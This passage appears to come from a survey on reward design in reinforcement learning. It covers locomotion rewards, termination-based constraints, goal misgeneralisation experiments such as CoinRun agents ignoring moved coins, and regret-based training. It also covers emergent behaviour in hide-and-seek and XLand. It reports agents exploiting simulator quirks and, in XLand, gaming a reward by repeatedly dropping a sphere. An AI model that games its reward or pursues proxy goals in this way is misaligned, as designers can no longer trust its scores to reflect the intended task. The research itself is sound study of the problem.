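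### The fifteen-minute recipe

Seo and colleagues describe their approach as minimalist, adding a reward term only if necessary. Two terms reward the robot for following the commanded speed and turning rate, and a third is a survival bonus. The other terms guide how high the feet swing, keep the joints near a default pose, keep the feet parallel and uncrossed, hold the torso upright, and discourage abrupt changes in the policy's actions.

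The penalty weights also change during training. They start low and rise as episodes get longer, which happens as the robot learns not to fall. To see why this helps, suppose an untrained robot earns 1 per step for staying up and 0.2 for following the command, but loses 2 for jerky movement and poor posture. Each step is then worth −0.8, so the robot gets a higher return by falling immediately than by staying up. With the penalties at a tenth of their full weight, each step is worth +1, and the robot gains by staying up longer. The schedule is a curriculum applied to the reward, much like terrain that gets harder as the robot improves.

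The formula is also short because other parts of the training set-up do work that longer rewards assign to extra terms.

| Problem | Reward term or constraint | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Body hits the ground or an obstacle | Collision penalty (Luo and colleagues, *CAP*) | End the episode when anything but a foot touches the ground (Seo and colleagues) |
| Joint reaches the end of its range | Penalty near the limit (*CAP*) | Restrict the commands to the joint's range (Seo and colleagues) |
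| Motor torque is too high | Torque penalty (*CAP*) | Limit torque in the robot's software (Zhuang and colleagues) |
| Feet drag | Foot-height term (Seo and colleagues) | Train on bumpy ground (Zhuang and colleagues) |
| Robot fidgets when told to stand | Default-pose constraint (Chane-Sane and colleagues) | Give a standing command 20% of the time (Seo and colleagues) |

Seo and colleagues add mirrored copies of the training data, which encourages an even gait without a symmetry term in the reward. They restricted the command range to stabilise training, not to protect the joints, and later found that training could work without the restriction.

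Their recipe shows that a humanoid can learn to walk with fewer reward terms than usual. They do not report what happens when they remove any of the nine terms, so fewer might be enough. The foot-height term would be the most interesting to remove, because their robots already trained on rough ground, where dragging the feet is a disadvantage.

### What variety can replace

Varied training environments can replace a reward term when the unwanted behaviour makes the robot fall or lose speed in some of them. Stability terms are the clearest example. A robot that leans too far may walk well until something pushes it. If pushes are common in training, leaning reduces the robot's future reward, so the designer has less need to penalise it directly.

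Seo and colleagues normally pushed their simulated humanoids every 5 to 10 seconds, but in a harder version they did so every 1 to 3 seconds, or up to 20 times in a full episode. Their two algorithms, which reuse old experience, still learned quickly, while PPO struggled. Pushes can therefore replace a stability term only if the algorithm can learn despite them. Seo and colleagues kept their posture terms throughout, so it is unclear how much of the stability came from the pushes.

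The case for replacing foot-height terms is somewhat stronger. Zhuang and colleagues used no such term and instead generated bumpy ground to force the robot to lift its feet. The robot can then learn how much clearance it needs, whereas a designer who sets a target height has to guess. But the robot will lift its feet only as high as the training bumps require.

Varied terrain cannot replace a reward term for a quality that does not otherwise affect the reward on any terrain. A loud gait covers as much ground as a quiet one. A limp may be efficient on grass, stairs and gravel, and training on more kinds of ground would not make it look less alarming to a customer. If the designer cares about noise or appearance, some part of the training has to represent that preference.

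Wear falls between these cases. An ordinary simulator doesn't model gearbox wear, so a destructive gait doesn't lower the return. A designer could model motor temperature and make hot motors weaker, so that training would discourage overheating. But this requires an accurate model of the motor, and damage that builds up over months would hardly affect the return of a 20-second episode. A penalty or a hard limit is much easier to write.

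### Removing terms from a parkour reward

Cheng and colleagues tested two parts of their reward. In one version, they removed the penalty for stepping within 5 centimetres of an edge. In the other, they replaced the reward for speed towards the waypoint with the more common one for following a speed command relative to the robot's own body. The table gives average progress along simulated courses, where 1 is the maximum.

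| Terrain | Full reward | No edge penalty | Body-relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdles | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| High steps | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Gaps | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Tilted ramps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| All terrains | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Edge contacts, all terrains | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The body-relative reward fails because it measures "forward" relative to the robot's own body, so a robot that turns away from a hurdle and walks past it keeps earning reward. The robot scored 0.90 on the hurdles by walking around them. It could not walk around the high steps, where it just bumped into the step and tried again. Changing the frame of reference in one reward term kept the robot from learning a skill that the terrain was meant to train.

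The edge penalty made almost no difference to how far the robot got in simulation. If anything, the robot got slightly further without it, so a designer who chose reward terms by simulated score would have dropped the penalty. But the real robot, running the policy trained without the penalty, placed its feet close to edges and sometimes missed and fell. Cheng and colleagues report much higher success with the full reward, although they ran five trials per setting, so one fall changes a success rate by 20 percentage points.

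A habit that is harmless in simulation can be dangerous on a real robot. In a simulator where the foot always lands exactly on target, aiming 1 centimetre inside the edge of a foothold is as safe as aiming 5 centimetres inside. If the real foot lands off target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, it misses the foothold about 31% of the time with the first aim and about 0.6% of the time with the second.

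Adding landing errors to the simulator might therefore have the same effect as the penalty. But noise in the robot's perception made performance worse when Cheng and colleagues trained a policy on noisy terrain maps and kept the edge penalty. Progress fell to 0.82 and edge contacts rose to 0.20, probably because the policy could no longer locate the edges precisely.

### Constraints enforced by ending episodes

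A penalty puts a price on a violation, and the robot will pay that price whenever the extra speed is worth more. For a motor that breaks above a certain torque, a limit is more natural than a price. Chane-Sane and colleagues enforce limits by reducing the reward the robot can still earn after a violation. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, assigns each step a termination probability:

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i \,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

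Here $c_i$ is how far the robot exceeds limit $i$ (zero if it stays within the limit), $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i$ is the highest termination probability for that limit. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by $1-\delta$. A violation does not send the simulated robot back to the start, so it can still practise recovering.

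For example, the small four-legged robot Solo-12 has a torque limit of 3 newton metres per joint. Suppose a knee uses 3.6, which exceeds the limit by 0.6, and the largest recent violation is 1.2. The ratio is 0.5. With $p_i = 0.05$, as at the start of training for most limits, $\delta$ is 0.025. With $p_i = 0.25$, as at the end, it is 0.125. If the violation continues for ten steps, the robot keeps 78% of its future reward with the starting $p_i$ and 26% with the final one.

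With this method, the designer takes the torque limit from the motor's specifications instead of tuning it. A robot that violates the limit loses a share of its future reward rather than a fixed amount, so doubling the whole reward would not weaken the limit. The method still needs rewards that are zero or positive, because otherwise the robot could gain from violations.

The robot can also violate the limits if doing so earns enough extra reward. A torque cap in the robot's software is stricter. Zhuang and colleagues limited each joint to 25 newton metres, below the 33.5 that the motors can briefly produce.

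The gradual probabilities were essential. Solo-12 had more than 60 constraints. If each one held independently on 95% of an untrained robot's steps, all 60 would hold on fewer than 5% of steps, so ending the reward at every violation would leave the robot almost nothing to learn from. In simulation on flat ground, this strict version earned a reward of 0, as did a version that treated every constraint as hard. The full method earned 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, while an established constrained-learning method earned 593 and exceeded it 8% of the time.

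Chane-Sane and colleagues also tested the effect of style rules on the real robot. The rules kept the body level and the hips within a narrow range, and set how long each foot should stay in the air. One version always applied the rules, and two others applied them only when the robot's height readings showed flat ground. Those two differed in whether following the speed command was a reward or another constraint. Each result for a single obstacle combines 40 attempts, ten from each of four trained policies.

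| Obstacle | Style rules everywhere | Flat ground only, speed as reward | Flat ground only, speed as constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, head-on | 50% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 40% | 42.5% | 85% |
| Slope | 30% | 97.5% | 95% |
| High platform | 17.5% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Average | 34.4% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| Time above torque limit | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Style rules that suit flat ground can be harmful on other terrain. A robot that had to keep its body level could not tilt to climb onto a platform, and it also exceeded the torque limit more often. This supports part of the case for simple rewards, which is that a single way of moving is harder to prescribe when the terrain is more varied. Dropping the rules only where they get in the way has a drawback, because the objective then changes with the terrain.

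Posture penalties in ordinary rewards carry the same risk. In *CAP*, the penalty on torso height is 12 times the squared distance from 0.72 metres. Crouching 30 centimetres below that height would reduce the reward by 1.08 per step, more than half the maximum reward for facing the commanded direction. The penalty does little harm on stairs and hurdles, but it would discourage the robot from crawling under a barrier. Chane-Sane and colleagues taught Solo-12 to crouch by adding a limit on its height. Zhuang and colleagues used only a low barrier to get their robot to crouch.

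### Energy penalties and gaits

A penalty on energy use can replace several style terms because many ugly movements, such as kicking the air, shaking a leg and stamping, use energy without moving the robot forward. Zhuang and colleagues took their energy term from a 2021 project by Fu and colleagues, who reported that minimising energy consumption leads legged robots to develop gaits.

Penalizing energy use can also make the gait depend on speed. Suppose walking at $v$ metres per second uses $20 + 60v^2$ watts and trotting uses $60 + 20v^2$. At 0.5 metres per second, walking uses 35 watts and trotting uses 65. At 1.5 metres per second, walking uses 155 watts and trotting uses 105. A robot that has to keep to a target speed and is penalized for energy use should therefore walk when the target is low and trot when it is high, even though the reward formula stays the same and doesn't describe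 either gait.

Penalizing the square of each joint's power, as Zhuang and colleagues did, also spreads the work across joints. One joint at 200 watts incurs twice the penalty of two joints at 100 watts each, although the total power is the same. This discourages the robot from overloading a single motor, so the term partly serves as a safety penalty.

The size of the energy weight still matters. Suppose each of the 12 joints works at 100 watts during a leap. With the weight that Zhuang and colleagues used for leaping, the penalty is 0.24 per step. With their weight for crawling, it would be 2.4. A robot that stands still when its target speed is 1 metre per second loses only 1 per step, so the higher weight could make standing still score better than leaping. That may be why demanding skills had lower energy weights.

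Saving energy also does not guarantee a safe or attractive gait. Cheng and colleagues say their robot tended to step near edges to save energy, so part of the reward had encouraged the behaviour that the edge penalty was meant to stop. On flat ground, a robot may use the least energy by dragging its feet.

### Learning style from recorded movement

Natural-looking movement can be easier to specify with recordings than with a formula. In motion tracking, the reward measures how closely the robot follows a recorded movement from moment to moment. Seo and colleagues used this method to train a humanoid to dance for more than two minutes, lift a box and push an object, and they ran the policies on a real robot. Their reward has few terms and comes from an earlier system, BeyondMimic.

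In this arrangement, the robot learns its style of movement from the recording and becomes robust by training under varied conditions. Seo and colleagues varied friction, mass and motor response, and pushed the robot during training. BeyondMimic had kept such variation to a minimum, but Seo and colleagues found that it made the real robot's behaviour more stable. But motion tracking gives the robot little freedom to invent a movement, and a recording made on a flat floor does not show how to cross a gap.

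An adversarial motion prior is less strict. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish short pieces of recorded movement from the robot's own, and the robot earns reward when the discriminator cannot tell them apart. The robot can choose where to go and which movements to combine, as long as each short piece resembles the recordings. The discriminator replaces many handwritten style terms, but the designer has to choose suitable recordings and weight the style reward against the task reward. In the earlier experiment with six-legged robots, adding a style reward of this kind made a large difference even on difficult terrain.

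Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, used such a prior to train a humanoid for long outdoor walks. They first trained a teacher policy in simulation with a task reward, the motion prior and exact terrain information. They then trained a student policy to produce similar actions, and finally replaced its exact terrain information with estimates from a depth camera. The student's reward was

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \beta\,\ell_{t+1}$$

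where $\ell_{t+1}$ is the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's in the next state. This term discourages the student from entering situations where it no longer acts like the teacher.

Sun and colleagues compared this reward with simpler versions while the student still had exact terrain information. Students trained with the full method reached the highest average terrain level, about 5.5. Those that only matched the teacher's current action levelled off around 5.1, and those with the task reward alone stayed below 5.0. The task reward therefore accounted for most of the progress, and imitation helped mainly on the hardest terrain. But all the students started with part of the teacher's network, so even those given only the task reward had not learned from it alone.

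The real humanoid completed 69 of 70 trials on seven types of terrain and also finished a continuous 1.5-kilometre outdoor route. These results show that a robot with a learned style can cope with varied ground. They do not show how much the motion prior contributed, because the main comparisons tested terrain estimation and imitation of the teacher.

### Training time and the cost of tuning

Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with rough ground, pushes and randomised physics. Parkour systems took much longer. Zhuang and colleagues spent up to 18 hours training each of five skills on an older card, then trained one camera-based policy to copy them all. Cheng and colleagues needed just under 20 hours, as did Luo and colleagues. These times are not directly comparable, because the parkour robots also had to learn to use camera images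 and to cross obstacles much more difficult than rough ground.

When training is faster, a reward with fewer terms saves less tuning time. Suppose a designer tries three weights for each term, one term at a time. A nine-term reward needs 27 runs, and a 20-term reward needs 60. At 20 hours per run on one graphics card, tuning takes 22.5 days for the shorter reward and 50 days for the longer one. At 15 minutes per run, it takes less than seven hours and 15 hours, respectively.

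Fast training thus makes a reward with many terms more practical, whether a person or a language model proposes the changes. Hardware tests are still necessary, as the edge penalty shows, and they take as long as before. Each extra term that matters only on the real robot needs trials there to set its weight, and a bad weight can break the robot.

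## When the agent learns a different goal from the reward

Training tests a policy only in the environments it includes. If two goals require the same actions in all of those environments, an agent pursuing either goal gets the same reward, so training may produce either one. The difference shows only when the environment changes and the two goals require different actions.

In CoinRun, the game Cobbe and colleagues used to test generalisation, the coin is at the far right of every level, so a character that always runs to the right-hand end also collects it. The table compares the goal of collecting the coin with the goal of reaching the right-hand end. A coin is worth 10, but coins the character runs into by accident earn nothing.

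| Goal the policy pursues | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Run to the right-hand end | 10 | 0 |

If the coin is at the end of every training level, a policy that seeks the coin and a policy that runs to the end of the level take the same actions and get the same returns, so the update cannot favour either. The reward formula is correct, but nothing in training makes the agent learn to seek the coin.

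Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Researchers call this learned goal a proxy goal. Once conditions change, the agent scores badly on the reward formula, unlike an agent that hacks its reward, which scores well on it.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, each with a coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

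An agent that ignores coins still collects many of them, because some lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Without the crude program for comparison, a 59% success rate might suggest that the agent had partly learned the right goal.

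Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to miss it and run to the end, and moving it in a larger share of levels helped more.

The researchers also examined what the agents had learned in place of the original goal. PPO trains a value estimate alongside the policy. This estimate was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and it peaked where the agent touched the end wall. Across 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. This suggests the proxy "get to the wall". But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases, so the policy had apparently learned "move right". One reward had therefore produced two different proxies in the same agent, and correcting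 the value estimate might not have been enough to correct the behaviour.

### Mazes, keys and chests

In a second task, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when Langosco and colleagues moved it, the trained mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and made the region larger in steps. The agents got better at mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. This may be because heading for the corner is a good first move as long as the cheese is near it.

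CoinRun agents needed less variation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Enough variation for one task can therefore be too little for another.

Another maze experiment put the target at a random place in each maze, so the agent could not use location as a clue. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the line blocked the way to the gem. Training had given the agent no reason to prefer shape over colour, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer intended the line to be the goal. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result in small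 mazes without dead ends, so the preference for colour does not seem to depend on difficult navigation.

In the last task, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so nearly every key was worth collecting, but the test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Collecting keys had been a necessary step towards the reward, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn such a proxy because it gives them more frequent feedback than the goal.

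A policy that simply fails in a new environment has a different problem from one that pursues the wrong goal. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand expression is the probability of the path if the policy is pursuing some goal $R$, and the right-hand one is its probability if the policy follows some fixed rule $d$ that reacts only to its current input. Each $\eta$ measures how plausible a goal or rule is beforehand. Low reward and a higher value on the left together indicate goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 0.99 that paths leading efficiently to the wrong place were goal-directed, and only 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The researchers had scripted these paths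 to imitate each kind of failure, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

### Which features vary

The 100,000 training levels differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, so the agents learned to run and jump through levels they had never seen. But this variety could not teach them to pursue the coin, because the coin's position never changed. The goal an agent learns depends on whether the features that accompany the reward vary separately from it.

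The size of the incentive shows why. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels with a moved coin, and $a$ the chance of hitting a moved coin by accident. If both policies otherwise complete every level, pursuing the coin earns more per level than running to the end by

$$10\,\alpha\,(1-a)$$

This expression does not depend on the number of levels, so when $\alpha$ is zero, the difference is zero however many levels there are. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and Armstrong and colleagues' 55.5% for $a$, the difference is about 0.09 on a reward of 10. An incentive of less than 1% of the reward may therefore have been enough to change which goal the agents learned.

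Straight tracks may create a similar ambiguity in locomotion. Heess and colleagues rewarded their agents for moving along a track in one fixed direction. On such a track, "follow the track", "move in this direction" and "get away from the starting point" are nearly the same goal, even when the hurdles are randomised. A track that curved back on itself would separate these goals. The 2017 robustness tests changed things like the ground and motor strength, so they cannot show which goal the agents had learned. The goal was less ambiguous for Schulman and colleagues' humanoid, because its target moved repeatedly to new places during training.

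### Training on high-regret levels

A designer who knows which features go together can vary them separately, but often nobody knows, and levels that separate the goals may be rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could find these levels by searching for high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets.

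They first proved that ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy does as well as possible on all the other levels, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best. Real training stops within some small $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at a policy with the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it doesn't model which goals a network learns most easily.

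Minimax regret training judges a policy on the mix of levels where its regret is highest. A policy that ignores the coin has no regret when the coin is at the end and high regret when it is elsewhere, so a program that looks for high regret will choose levels with moved coins. Write $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the average regret of policy $\pi$ on a mix of levels $\Lambda$. If training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case regret, then

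$$G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \;\le\; \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \;\le\; \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon$$

The first step holds because the mix of levels in deployment is one the program could have chosen. The last step holds because a policy that observes the whole level can act optimally in every level, which makes the smallest worst-case regret zero. The policy's average return in deployment is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, however common the separating levels are there. The guarantee covers only levels the program could have chosen, and it is weaker for agents that cannot observe the whole level.

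Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three maze tasks based on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. The last column of the table shows the approximate share of these levels that agents needed to learn the intended goal when training levels were drawn at random.

| Task | Proxy goal | Separating levels | Share needed |
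|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | Ten keys, three chests | 10% |

With smaller shares of separating levels, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on the separating ones, so the failure was not a lack of skill. These thresholds depend on details of the set-up. In the dish task, the researchers marked the dish's position in six layers of the agent's input, and the cheese's in only one, to make the dish conspicuous. When the dish was also marked in only one layer, random sampling was fairly reliable even with few separating levels.

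Selecting levels by regret usually lowered the share of levels that had to separate the goals. In the corner task, every regret-based method tested learned the intended goal when 1% of levels separated the goals. ACCEL creates new levels by making edits to high-regret ones. With the exact regret, it gave the best results and remained robust in all three tasks at every share above zero.

The researchers could calculate exact regret only because they could compute the best possible return for each maze. A practical alternative is to subtract the current average return on a level from the highest return any attempt has achieved on it. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in the keys-and-chests task. An agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so the method probably underestimated the best possible return and made it seem that the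 agent had little left to learn from those levels.

The program also has to come across separating levels. Regret-based selection failed when the level generator produced none and edits could not turn an ordinary level into one. When edits could move the cheese to any free square, ACCEL filled its training set with separating levels even though the generator produced none.

Minimax selection, which picks the levels where the agent's return is lowest, failed here too. In the corner task, about 80% of the levels it selected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of those from the ordinary generator. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

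Regret-based training took about twice as long as random sampling in these experiments, but training longer with random sampling was not an adequate substitute. In the dish task, longer random training gradually corrected the agent's goal when 0.1% of levels separated the cheese from the dish. When the share was smaller, even 1.5 billion steps of random training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

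All these methods need a reward in the separating levels. Armstrong and colleagues, several of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, instead had their agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins without receiving any reward there. Their algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end, and a person could choose between them by looking at two images. After further training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. These results are hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary.

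### Inferring a reward from several environments

In the coin experiments, the designer knew the reward, but the policy learned a different goal. A similar ambiguity arises when a program must infer the reward from human feedback. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback from one environment can fit several rewards.

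They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If a person prefers one path to another, the preferred path must score at least as high, which limits the possible weights. In the coin game, let the features be whether the character gets the coin and whether it reaches the end, with weights $w_c$ and $w_e$. When the coin is at the end, a run achieves both or neither. A preference for achieving both shows only that

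$$w_c + w_e \ge 0$$

This allows a reward for the coin alone, $(1, 0)$, and a reward for the end alone, $(0, 1)$. More comparisons in the same kind of level will not help, because the two features never differ. In a level with the coin elsewhere, a person can prefer a run that gets only the coin to one that reaches only the end. This adds

$$w_c \ge w_e$$

and rules out $(0, 1)$. It still allows $(2, -1)$, which penalises reaching the end, so the second environment reduces the ambiguity without removing it. Larian and colleagues' theorem generalises the example. If a second environment makes possible a difference between paths that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce, then some wrong reward fits all the feedback from the first environment but not the feedback from both.

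Their method first selects the environments that add the most new constraints on the weights, then informative feedback within them. In one experiment, they generated 50 small grid worlds with the same true reward but different layouts, and held out ten for testing. The inferred reward led to zero regret on the held-out grids. In a second set of grids, with lava to avoid, regret was close to zero. Drawing the same amount of feedback at random from the training grids gave worse results in both sets.

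The random method could also draw on many layouts, so its disadvantage came from which layouts and feedback it used. In the lava grids, two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so comparing them revealed little about the most heavily weighted feature. The coin levels had the same weakness because they varied widely but differed little in the feature that mattered.

The method requires a teacher who already knows the true reward and how each training environment works. The tests also score the best policy for the inferred reward, so they leave out training an agent on that reward, the step that went wrong in CoinRun. An agent trained on a correctly inferred reward could still run past the coin if its training levels always had the coin at the end.

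### When the reward itself is wrong

Varied environments can separate the goal that the reward describes from goals that happen to accompany it, but they cannot correct a reward that describes the wrong goal. Suppose a designer wants the agent to collect coins but writes a reward of 10 for reaching the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end, the agent collects it anyway. If the designer then varies the coin's position across levels, a detour to collect it only delays the reward, so the agent learns to ignore the coin. Selecting levels by regret would have the same effect, because an agent that goes after coins has the highest regret on levels where the coin is far out of the way.

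Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the separating levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. Such errors matter more for their approach than for random sampling. If the reward is wrong in one level in 10,000, random sampling will rarely train on that level. A program that selects levels for high regret could choose it repeatedly, because an agent that does what the designer wants would score badly there.

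## Varied tasks and simple rewards outside locomotion

Simple rewards suit locomotion unusually well because distance is easy to measure and changes at every step, and because covering ground is nearly the whole task. Researchers have used rewards almost as simple to train agents to hide, use tools, pursue unfamiliar goals and solve physical puzzles. The variety in these projects comes from opponents, generated goals or generated machines as well as from the terrain.

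### Opponents as a source of variety

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

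An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns reward. After that, the hiders earn 1 per step while all of them are out of sight and −1 while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. The only other term is a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area, so agents get no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

All the agents learned by playing against each other with PPO. A team in a sealed fort earns 144, one point for each step after the preparation phase. Suppose the seekers learn to climb in after 48 of those steps and keep the hiders in view. The same fort then earns 48 − 96 = −48. The formula is unchanged, but a perfect strategy has become a losing one, and the hiders have a reason to learn something new. Behaviour went through six stages:

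1. Seekers chase and hiders run away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders build forts from boxes and lock them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers push ramps against the forts and climb in.
4. About 10 million episodes later, hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building.
5. By 380 million episodes in total, seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the fort.
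6. Hiders lock every box they are not using before they build.

Surfing works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it is not touching the ground. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage.

They also repeated the training with less variety and the same reward, a comparison that is missing from the 2017 locomotion experiments.

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
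|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

With randomly placed walls, the agents reached all six stages even when every game had one player per team and seven boxes of fixed shape. Without walls, they reached four stages when team size varied and two when it was fixed. These results are good evidence that the environment, as well as the reward, determines which skills appear. They are weaker evidence that variety itself matters, because removing the walls also removes something to build against. In a simpler arena, where the inner walls were fixed and only the doors moved, agents still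 learned to build forts, use ramps and defend against them. Training in the main arena with one fixed set of walls would show how much their random placement contributed.

The agents also needed a great deal of practice and some help beyond the reward. They took 132 million episodes to reach ramp defence. During training, the network that estimated future reward received information about the whole arena. When Baker and colleagues limited its input to what each agent could observe, the agents got no further than using ramps with the same computing budget.

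To test whether the skills were useful elsewhere, the researchers retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with untrained agents and with agents that had been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks, which involved finding and locking boxes or moving them to marked places. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states at keeping count of hidden boxes.

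The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, which seems very close to building a fort. The hide-and-seek agents reached the same final score as agents that started untrained, but learned slightly more slowly. Agents from the first stage of hide-and-seek, before any tool use, also transferred to the two building tasks about as well as those from later stages. An agent can evidently learn to build forts in one game without learning a general building skill.

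### Generated worlds and goals

In hide-and-seek the goal stays the same. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, varied the goal too. Their environment at DeepMind, XLand, generates three-dimensional worlds with ramps, platforms and movable objects, and gives each player a goal built from simple statements such as "the purple sphere is near the black pyramid". The agent sees the world in the first person and receives a description of its own goal. Its reward at each step is

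$$r_g(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

where each $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if a statement is true in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The minimum requires every statement in an option to be true, and the maximum lets the agent choose any option. An episode has 900 steps, so a player whose goal is true throughout would earn 900.

Each reward in XLand is simple, but the formula changes with the goal, unlike a forward-speed reward, which uses the same formula on every terrain. XLand's rewards still draw on a small set of shared relations, such as being near, holding and seeing, so practice on one goal can help with another.

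This reward was not enough to start learning from scratch. For the first two of five rounds of training, Stooke and colleagues replaced it with $|r_t - r_{t-1}|$, which rewards the agent whenever its goal becomes true or stops being true. Under the original reward, an agent that happens to satisfy its goal risks losing reward by touching anything, so it has little reason to experiment. The training system also selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. Without the task selection and the replacement reward, agents failed to learn any meaningful behaviour. In a later round, removing only the task selection lowered the score on the agent's weaker tasks by about 65%.

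The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks kept out of training, and Stooke and colleagues judged the rest impossible even for a human. Earning some reward is a low bar, because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. On a set of hand-designed tasks, the agent averaged a reward of 585 out of at most 900.

The failures fit the idea that agents learn to handle only what varies in training. In every generated training world, a player could climb out of wherever it fell. When Stooke and colleagues put a chasm with no exit between the agent and its target, the agent fell in and stayed there. But in another test it got onto a platform that had no ramp, a situation that also never occurred in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the platform, then froze the slab in place and walked up it.

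Reward hacking was possible even when the reward was only 0 or 1. In one task, the agent earned reward while a sphere was neither in its hands nor at the bottom of a slope. An agent from the fourth round repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, earning reward during each fall. The fifth-round agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body.

### Learning the rules during the test

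DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added hidden rules to XLand. For example, two objects might vanish when they touch, and a new one might appear. The agent, AdA, gets several trials at the same task and keeps its memory between them, so it can learn in the first trial what to do in the next. Its network weights do not change during the test.

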